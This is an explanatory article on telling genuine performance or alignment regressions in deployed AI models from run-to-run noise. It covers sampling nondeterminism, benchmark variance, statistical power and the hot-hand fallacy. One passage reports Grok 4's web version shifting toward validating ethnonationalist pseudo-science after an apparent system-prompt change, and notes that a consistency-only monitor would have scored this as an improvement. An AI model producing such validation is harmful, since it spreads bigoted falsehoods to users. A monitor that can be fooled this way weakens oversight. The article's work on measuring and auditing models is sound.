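# Telling real regressions in deployed AI models from sampling noise

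## What a regression is and how noise can imitate one

A regression is a lasting fall in how well a deployed AI system does a task or keeps to the behaviour its makers intended. The word comes from software testing, where it means that something that used to work no longer does. In ordinary software, a regression is usually easy to show because the same input gives the same output until somebody changes the program. But a system built on a large language model may answer the same request differently each time, so one bad answer after a good one is weak evidence that anything has changed.

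Suppose a programmer's coding assistant solved most of its tasks last week but fails three in a row this morning. Chance could explain this, since an assistant that solves four tasks in five will sometimes fail consecutive tasks. The tasks may also be harder, or they may come late in a long conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue although the tasks stayed equally difficult. Somebody may have changed the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Or the provider, the company that runs the model, may have changed the model itself. Only a change to the harness or the model could make this a regression, but the failures look the same to the programmer whatever the cause.

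### How a deployed system produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines, normally draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An early draw can affect the outcome of the whole run. For example, a coding assistant that happens to open the wrong file first may never find the bug. Random drawing is one of several sources of variation between runs.

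The model also reads more than the user's request. Its input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see, and the harness adds files, search results and the output of earlier steps. Besides the model, the system prompt and the harness, the deployed system includes a router that picks a machine, safety classifiers that may block a request, and the hardware, which can differ from one request to the next. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic serves its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google.

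Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats the response R at time t as a draw from a probability distribution Q, given the prompt and the history so far. Q depends on the model, the rule for choosing tokens, any retrieval of documents, and the deployment. Run-to-run variation is the spread among draws from the same Q, and a change is a lasting shift in Q. The two are hard to tell apart because outside observers see only the draws, not Q itself.

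A fixed name doesn't guarantee a fixed Q either. Many names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer model. OpenAI says the model behind its name "chat-latest" will be "regularly updated". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind the single name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A developer can avoid this by asking for a pinned version, which the provider promises not to alter. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) for each model name, but says the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The same weights can also behave differently from one host to another. *Silent Updates* found that the host Together AI ran one open model at a stated, reduced numerical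 precision, while another host, Groq, ran it at an undisclosed precision.

### Changed, worse, and felt to be worse

People who say a model "got worse" may mean that its outputs changed, that the quality of its outputs fell, or that they feel the quality fell. Any of these can be true without the others.

A model's outputs can change without any demonstrated loss of quality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this largely to training that had rewarded creature metaphors. The change was real, lasting and measurable, but no drop in evaluation scores revealed it, and whether it made the answers worse is mostly a matter of taste.

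Quality can also fall while the outputs stay the same. If parliament raises a tax, an unchanged model will keep giving the old rate when asked for the current one. This is an edge case, since nearly every regression involves a change in the outputs. More often, a drop in quality goes unnoticed because an average masks it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six model updates and six benchmarks, and finds that an update can raise average accuracy while the new version does worse on particular items. For someone whose work consists of those items, the update is a regression. Bad answers can also look fine, as in the conversation-history tests, where the replies grew more alike and stayed coherent as accuracy dropped.

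The feeling of decline can occur without either of the other two. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better answer, calls a tie or votes that both are bad. They kept only pairs in which both models were fixed versions. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Yet when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. They could still tell which answer was better, but their standards for an acceptable answer had risen. Individual voters became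 stricter over time, and new voters arrived with higher standards. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that seventeen of the eighteen most-judged models had deteriorated.

Part of the rise could have other causes. A fixed version can run behind a new system prompt, and the questions may have become harder, which the voting log can't show because it holds no prompt text. But when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation, the trend fell only to 1.57 points, and they also found it among pairs of open-weight models. A good part of the drift therefore seems to have been in the judges.

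*Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a poll on a technology site in which over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The poll measured the impressions of readers who chose to vote. Google may well have changed something, but a similar majority could say the same of an unchanged model in a year when its rivals improved.

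### Capability and alignment

The programmer is worried about a capability regression, in which the system becomes worse at doing what people ask. In an alignment regression, the system becomes worse at keeping to intended behaviour, such as telling the truth when a flattering answer would please, refusing dangerous requests, or staying within the permissions a user gave it. Either can change without the other, and a coding benchmark will not reveal a new tendency to flatter.

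*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a likely regression in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Researchers gave it a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science and scored how far each answer validated the idea. In October 2025, the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. The mean score through the API stayed at 24.8 over the same period. xAI documented no change, though Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts. The evidence comes from a single prompt and the cause is inferred, but the steady API score suggests that something around the model, such as its system prompt, had changed. The web version's scores also became far more consistent, so a monitor that checked only for erratic answers would have recorded an improvement.

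Judging whether behavior is intended, unlike judging capability, requires deciding whose intention counts. If xAI meant the new system prompt to have this effect, the company would not call it a regression, but an outside auditor still might.

### Three failures in a row

Suppose the assistant's true success rate is still 80%. Statisticians call that assumption the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For three given tasks, the chance that all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, so the programmer seems to have evidence of a regression.

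But nobody named those three tasks beforehand. The programmer noticed them because they failed, and would have noticed three failures on any other morning just as well. The fairer question is how often such a run turns up somewhere in, say, 100 tasks. Let a(n) be the probability that n tasks contain no run of three failures. For the first such run to end exactly at task n, the last three tasks must fail, the one before them must succeed, and the n − 4 tasks before that must contain no run. That has probability 0.8 × 0.008 × a(n − 4), so

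a(n) = a(n − 1) − 0.0064 × a(n − 4),

starting from a(0) = a(1) = a(2) = 1 and a(3) = 0.992. Working up to 100 gives a(100) ≈ 0.526. The chance of at least one run of three failures in 100 tasks is therefore about 47%, with nothing wrong at all. Somebody who sets 20 tasks a day would wait about eight working days, on average, for the first one.

The calculation treats tasks as independent and equally hard, but real tasks are neither. If half the tasks have a 95% success rate and half have 65%, the average is still 80%, but three hard tasks in a row will all fail 4.3% of the time, about five times as often as three tasks with an 80% success rate. Hard tasks tend to arrive together because they come from the same messy part of a project, so 47% is probably too low. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives the same score to a model that reliably gets 80% right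 and to one whose answers vary unpredictably. Rerunning a failed task from a fresh start helps to distinguish a consistent failure from a random one.

A small p-value is also not the probability that nothing has changed. Suppose the assistant's true success rate falls to 60% on one day in fifty. On those days, three given tasks all fail with probability 0.064, eight times the usual 0.008. Most days that open with three failures are still ordinary days, because ordinary days are so much more common. The share of days with three opening failures that are bad days is 0.02 × 0.064 / (0.02 × 0.064 + 0.98 × 0.008), or about 14%.

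"Complain after three failures in a row" is in effect a test, and a test can either give a false alarm when nothing has changed or miss a real regression. Its power is the probability that it detects a regression of a stated size. Over 100 tasks, this rule gives a false alarm 47% of the time. If the success rate has dropped to 75%, it signals 70% of the time. Because these rates are so close, a signal is only weak evidence of a regression.

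Counting all the successes works better than watching for runs. The standard error of a proportion measures how far an observed success rate typically differs from the true one. It is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n tasks. At 80% and 100 tasks it is 0.04, so an unchanged assistant will score between 72% and 88% in about 95% of such batches. Comparing a batch of 100 from before with a batch of 100 from after combines the noise of both. The standard error of the difference is 0.057, so noise could easily produce a gap of less than about 11 points. A true fall from 80% to 75% would produce a gap larger than that only about 13% of the time.

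Higher power takes more runs, and the number needed rises steeply as the drop in performance gets smaller. These figures are for separate batches of tasks, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| True success rate, before and after | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |

*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,600 runs per side for detecting a five-point difference. The same formula gives this result for success rates near 50%, where the noise is greatest. No individual user runs 1,600 comparable tasks in a week, so while a person can notice a collapse, they can't detect a five-point regression from impressions alone. At a company with a million daily requests, that regression would cause fifty thousand extra failures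 a day.

### Who can see what

Users see only the answers and whatever the interface displays. They can keep logs, save a few prompts to run again, and choose the settings on offer, but they rarely know which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers with both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated version was serving the chatbot. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company also periodically updates the system prompt in its Claude apps, and those updates do not apply to the API. People can still dispute what careful logs show. VentureBeat reported on a senior AI leader at a chip company who used logs and tool-use patterns to argue that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had regressed. The product's lead replied that one of the changes cited only hid the model's thinking from the interface, but Anthropic later confirmed three faults in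 the software around the model.

Developers who build products on an API control much more. They write their own system prompt and harness, can ask for a pinned version, and can run a fixed set of tasks whenever they like. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes the use of a bare alias as a design flaw and advises recording the exact version with every run. Developers cannot keep the provider's serving software from changing. They also have to decide which changes in behaviour matter to their application and how much deviation they can tolerate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) treats this decision, which no monitoring tool makes for them, as central to the job.

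The provider has the most information about a deployed model, but noise can still obscure a regression. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that engineers investigating complaints about the company's coding agent, Codex, could trace a single bad conversation to the hardware that had served it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that the company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem.

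Auditors (outside researchers or regulators who check a provider's claims) can choose their own prompts and repeat them on a schedule, but they see the same answers as any other customer. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers using public documents and API access. Seven published quantitative safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering is the one those results describe, and six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Identifying the deployed model is technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, which an auditor can record and check later.

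## Where the variation between runs comes from

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, since the serving software normally draws each token at random. The probabilities come from scores called logits, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula, known as the softmax. Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature:

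P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first token 73% of the time. At 0.5, it picks it 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 100%. The software treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to always pick the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding.

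Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier measurements, because it changes the system's behaviour, unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. Lowering it can change results substantially. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested a coding model called DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of their tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Monitoring it at zero would therefore measure behaviour quite different from what users get.

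### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it should always give the same one. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. As a result, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

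Computing each logit takes a very large number of additions. Rounding usually shifts the result too little to matter, but a tiny shift can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another, so the two runs produced different text from that token on.

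The order of addition differs from one request to the next mainly because the server's load changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. The routines that run on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Another common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this explanation for the computations that language models normally use to produce text. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

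To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The runs produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new kernels were slower, and a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Answers are also guaranteed to match only within one type of hardware and one software version. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system, ReproFuse, that extends this guarantee across different kinds of GPU.

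A provider may send successive requests to different machines. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probabilities of the possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages. Either this routing or the batching of requests could have caused the fluctuations.

Batch-invariant inference does not remove the deliberate randomness of sampling or prevent failures outside the model. In a fully deterministic system, any difference in the output would prove that something had changed. But a harmless update could also reverse many near-ties, causing some tasks to newly fail and others to newly pass. Distinguishing a regression from these changes would still take statistics.

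Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding alone can change a score. They ran four open models with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. None of these choices should affect a model's ability. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary with 32-bit numbers.

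The 9-point figure comes from a contest with only 30 problems, and the share of heads in 30 coin flips would vary by about as much. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each contest problem and averaged the results, all four models' scores varied by less than one point between set-ups. Rounding seems mostly to have changed which problems the models solved, with little effect on how many they solved on average.

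### Why agent runs vary more

Each step an agent takes depends on the ones before, so a random difference early on can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce it.

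In one example, a model was run twice at temperature zero on the same task, adding a method to a class in the Django web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

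*WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, contains an accidental experiment of the same kind. It compared agents with and without a simulated user who gives feedback after a failed first attempt. Since the feedback can't affect first attempts, those in both conditions were reruns of the same system at temperature zero. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. With a second model, the figure was 12.7%.

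Some agent tests vary much less between runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reran tool-calling tests at temperature zero on three services and found that only 0.7% to 2.7% of the items ever flipped. Length plausibly explains the difference, since a short structured command has far fewer near-ties than a long programming session. Anyone setting up a monitor should measure the variation on their own tasks instead of relying on a figure from other tests.

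### Time limits, broken tools and faulty grading

Agent runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Many tasks download software from outside registries, and *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that running a benchmark at scale easily exceeds those registries' rate limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of trials because of infrastructure failures. If a monitor counts such trials as failed tasks, a rise in infrastructure failures will look like a regression in the model.

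It is better to rerun interrupted runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) needed 768 scored runs from eight agents and replaced 341 interrupted runs. The evaluators decided whether to replace a run based on how it had ended, never on its score, so that they could not discard unlucky runs and keep lucky ones.

Time limits are harder to handle, because either the agent or the provider can cause a timeout. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that slow responses and retries used up part of the time allowed for each task on Terminal-Bench 2, and that removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on the same benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. The maintainers have since given every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 an eight-hour limit,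 which leading models rarely reach.

Grading can go wrong too. In an earlier paper, also titled *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, though the ranking of the agents barely changed. A test that always rejects a correct solution lowers every day's score equally, while a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same solution, adds noise. If somebody repairs a test halfway through the monitoring period, or if the language model used as a judge changes, the score can jump even though the system under test stays the same.

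### The variance of a benchmark score

The choice of tasks is another source of variation, and its effect depends on whether the tasks stay the same from day to day. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and the system attempts each one K times, with success probability pᵢ on task i. Each attempt scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the benchmark score S is the average over all nK attempts.

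Start with a fixed set of tasks. A single attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when pᵢ is 0.5 and zero when the task always passes or always fails. If attempts are independent, their variances add, and dividing the total by nK divides its variance by (nK)²:

Var(S, fixed tasks) = Σᵢ K pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nK)² = W / (nK)

where W is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. This is the variation within tasks.

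Now suppose somebody draws the n tasks at random from a large pool. The draw may happen to be easy or hard, so the expected score itself varies. If V is the variance of the success probabilities in the pool, the average of n of them has variance V/n. By the law of total variance, the two parts add, with W now standing for the mean over the pool:

Var(S, fresh tasks) = V/n + W / (nK)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Repeating each task reduces only the second. In an example from Miller, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Running each task four times halves the total variance, but repeats can never remove more than two-thirds of it.

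With one attempt per task, the variance of the score is (V + W)/n. V is the mean of p² minus μ², and W is μ minus the mean of p², where μ is the mean success probability. They sum to μ(1 − μ), so the variance is μ(1 − μ)/n. This is the usual binomial formula, and it is the right one for a programmer whose work brings new tasks every day.

But when a monitor reruns the same tasks, each pᵢ stays the same as long as the system is unchanged. If the tasks happen to be easy, they raise every day's score equally. The V/n part therefore shifts all the scores together, and only W/(nK) makes them vary from day to day, so the binomial error is too wide for detecting change.

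The measurements of Bjarnason and colleagues fit this. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks with one of the harnesses. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points at that average, but the observed figure over ten runs was 1.5. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, where the formula gives 2.2 points and the observed figure was 1.1.

### Fifty tasks, rerun every day

If a monitor runs each of 50 tasks once a day and the average score is 50%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points, regardless of what the tasks are like.

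If every task has a success probability p of 0.5, W is 0.25 and the formula is right. The number of tasks passed typically differs from 25 by three or four. If instead 25 of the tasks almost always fail (p = 0.02) and the other 25 almost always pass (p = 0.98), W is only 0.0196. The standard error is then √(0.0196/50), or 2.0 points, and the number passed typically differs from 25 by one.

| | All tasks near 0.5 | Half near 0, half near 1 |
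|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Binomial standard error | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Standard error on the same tasks | 7.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Chance of a fall of five or more tasks from one day to the next, with no change | 18% | 0.14% |

A drop of five tasks is almost no evidence of a regression in the first case but strong evidence in the second. Someone who used the binomial error for both cases would dismiss the drop each time.

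Running each task at least twice while the system is presumably unchanged gives an estimate of W. For a task with c successes in K runs, c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), and the average over tasks estimates W. With two runs, that average is half the share of tasks that flip. The 11.5% flip rate in *WatchPoint* gives a W of about 0.058, which means a standard error of 3.4 points for a set of 50 similar tasks. Using the variance of a few overall scores instead is far less reliable. In Wang's simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task one.

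The same reasoning applies to comparing two versions of a model. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) considers two versions that each solve about half the tasks and disagree on about 10% of them. Treating the two scores as independent overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. The paper instead proposes a form of McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one version solved and the other did not.

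The narrower error applies only to whether the system has changed on these particular tasks. For any claim about work in general, the error must also include the variation between tasks.

### Related tasks and related days

All these formulas treat tasks and attempts as independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs in one program. If one task in a group is hard, the others probably are too, so ten related tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. If each group has m tasks and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 fresh tasks in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises from 7.1 points to 12.2.

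Miller calculated standard errors for real benchmarks, accounting for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected error was about three times the naive one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

When a monitor reruns the same tasks each day, similar difficulty within a group of tasks doesn't add variation, because the difficulty stays the same. But a single cause can make several tasks fail on the same day. For example, a registry outage stops every task that needs a certain package, and slow responses at a busy time can cause failures across the whole set. Because these failures are not independent, W/(nK) understates how much the score will vary.

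Suppose daily conditions shift the whole score with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the random variation between attempts. For 50 tasks with pass rates near 0.5, running each task 20 times on the same day instead of once cuts the within-task error from 7.1 points to 1.6. The daily score will still have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, because every attempt that day shares the same conditions. Spreading the attempts over different hours and days therefore reduces the error more than adding attempts in one sitting.

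Conditions can also persist from day to day. A week of heavy traffic makes the results of neighbouring days similar, so seven days of results contain less information than seven independent ones. If the correlation between daily scores is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the average over a long period has about three times the variance it would have if the days were independent. The differences between neighbouring days have only half the variance. Someone who estimates the noise from these daily differences will therefore underestimate it and raise false alarms when comparing one month with the next.

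## How people judge streaks of good and bad answers

Most of what psychologists know about how people judge runs of success and failure comes from basketball. Players and fans commonly believe in the "hot hand", meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. A user who thinks a model is having a bad week believes something similar about failures. Researchers treated the hot hand as a textbook illusion for thirty years, then found a statistical error in the main evidence against it. It is easy to make the same error when analysing a log of AI failures.

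### The Cornell shooting experiment

In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky called belief in the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss.

The three psychologists looked for such a gap in records of professional games, but defenders may guard a player more closely after he scores. Their main test was therefore a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Nearly all took 100 shots each, from a distance at which they made about half. The players made an average of 49% of their shots after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses in a row, a difference with a p-value of 0.49. One player was strikingly streaky, but the psychologists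 pointed out that one significant result in 26 could be chance.

Their explanation was that people believe in a "law of small numbers", meaning they expect even a short sequence to look typical of the process behind it. People expect coin flips to alternate, so four heads in a row seem to need a cause. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) describes how this view became the academic consensus and a support for economic models of overconfident investors.

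### Three flips of a coin

*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) proved that the Cornell comparison was biased against finding a hot hand. We can see why with three flips of a fair coin by calculating, for each possible sequence, the share of flips right after a head that are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
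| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and the share is defined for only six of them. The average of those six shares is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%, although each flip is independent of the others.

The coin is fair. Over the whole table, eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads. The bias comes from averaging the shares across sequences. HHH contributes two flips and HTT only one, yet each sequence counts once in the average, so sequences in which the heads bunch together get too little weight.

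The same thing happens with 100 shots. A player with a constant 50% chance should appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The 25 Cornell players who had both kinds of streak shot an average of 3 points better after three hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure for this bias, the average difference rose to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. That is about the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA. Nineteen of the 25 players shot better after hits, five of them significantly so.

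As a check, they ran a permutation test, which shuffles a player's hits and misses many times and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled sequences with a difference at least as large as the real one. The same bias affects the shuffled and real sequences, so it cannot distort the comparison. This test agreed with the corrected figures.

The bias is larger in shorter sequences. In a replication with Olympic players, who took 40 shots each, the raw difference was −2 percentage points and the corrected difference was about +18. In the NBA's three-point contest, the corrected difference was +8 percentage points. *hey guess what there really is a hot hand* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, called the discovery "big news".

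### How strong is the hot hand?

Ritzwoller and Romano accept that the bias exists but question how much the corrected data can prove. They trace most of the evidence in the Cornell experiment to the one streaky player, Shooter 109. He missed nine shots in a row, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18 and made 16 in a row. Without him, only one of their eight tests of the whole group remained significant.

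They also calculated the power of such experiments. They assumed that half the players shoot 3.8 percentage points better than usual after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses, which they consider generous. By their formula, detecting this with 80% power takes about 17,000 shots. The Cornell players took 2,515, which gives a power of roughly 24%. An experiment with so little power could not have shown that the hot hand was an illusion, and it provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

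Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, replied with a broader analysis of four controlled experiments. They found strong evidence of streaks, which recurred in the same people across sessions spread over six months. Expert observers could also predict which shooters would get the hottest.

The evidence from real games is less clear. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) describes a study by Jeremy Arkes of one NBA season, in which making a free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found that some players are streaky in games, but that the average player does worse than expected after consecutive hits. Molyneux (2017) objects that controlled experiments cannot vindicate the fans, since their beliefs are about real games. The fans in the 1985 survey expected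 a gap of 19 percentage points, far more than Arkes found at the free-throw line. Streaks are probably real for at least some players, but fans seem to exaggerate them.

Arkes had to deal with the opposite problem. Pooling players makes one hit seem to cause the next, because good shooters tend to make both free throws and poor shooters tend to miss both. *From streaks to synergies* (Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that NBA teams won 54.5% of games that followed a win, and treats the excess over 50% as a sign of momentum. But a league without momentum would produce the same 54.5% if half the teams always had a 65% chance of winning and half a 35% chance. The paper's comparison with shuffled results for each team and season is more convincing. In that comparison, winning streaks of six games were about 15% more common than chance would predict, while long losing streaks were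 not clearly more common.

### When failures follow failures in a log

Suppose a user gives an assistant ten tasks a day and suspects that its failures come in streaks. Each evening, the user looks at the tasks that came right after a failure and calculates the share that also failed. After a few months, the user averages the daily shares.

If the assistant always fails 20% of tasks, independently of what came before, this average will be about 14%. By the formula of Miller and Sanjurjo, the expected share for a day with f failures in n tasks is (f − 1)/(n − 1), which is 1/9, or 11%, for two failures in ten tasks. Loosely speaking, one failure is the starting point, which leaves only one for the other nine places. The same calculation for tasks that follow a success gives an average failure rate of 22%. So in the log of a steady assistant, failures will seem less likely after a failure. A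 user who found 20% in both cases would probably conclude, as the Cornell researchers did, that there were no bad spells, but the equal rates are a hint of clustering.

Pooling the counts from all days before dividing largely removes this bias, but it can introduce the one from the basketball league. If some days have hard tasks and others have easy ones, failures will follow failures in the pooled log even if the assistant never changes.

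Shuffling the order of outcomes within each day avoids both problems. On a day with four failures in ten tasks, the failures can fall in 210 arrangements, and only seven put all four together. If the order were random, four consecutive failures would occur on 3.3% of such days. The test should cover every day in the log, because days chosen for their streaks will look streaky even if the order is random. Shuffling within days can't detect a problem that lasts all day; that requires comparing different days.

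A real cluster of failures can have several causes. In *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, Yaari and Eisenmann (2011) found streaks in five seasons of NBA free throws and asked whether success breeds success or players have better and worse periods. They leaned towards the second explanation but could not settle the question. An AI model's early mistake in a long conversation stays in the text it reads and can cause later ones. Between fresh conversations with no shared memory, one failure cannot cause another, so a cluster points to something the tasks had in common, such as their difficulty, a busy service or a changed system.

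A regression doesn't have to produce clusters either. If an assistant's success rate falls from 80% to 70% and stays there, its failures may be as randomly scattered as before. The user can detect the drop only by comparing the success rates before and after it.

### Why a stable model can seem to get worse

People who have a striking first week with a model usually have a more ordinary second one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which is unrelated to a regression in a deployed system. Suppose many people each try 20 tasks a week on a new model with a constant success rate of 80%. About 7% of them will succeed at least 19 times in the first week. This lucky group will average 80% in the second week, and 94% of them will do worse than before. They are also the people most likely to have praised the model in public. About 9% of people will succeed 13 times or fewer in the first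 week. Most of them would see an improvement in the second, but some will have stopped using the model.

Choosing between models has the same effect. If a developer tries four models that each have a true success rate of 80%, and keeps the one that scores highest on 20 tasks, that model will average about 89% in the trial and 80% afterwards.

Users may also set harder tasks as they come to trust a model. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 30% to 60% of the user's work, the overall success rate falls from 86% to 77%, with no change in the model. This shift seems plausible for coding assistants, where people often start with small fixes and move on to whole features, but a user can confirm it only by recording the kind of each task.

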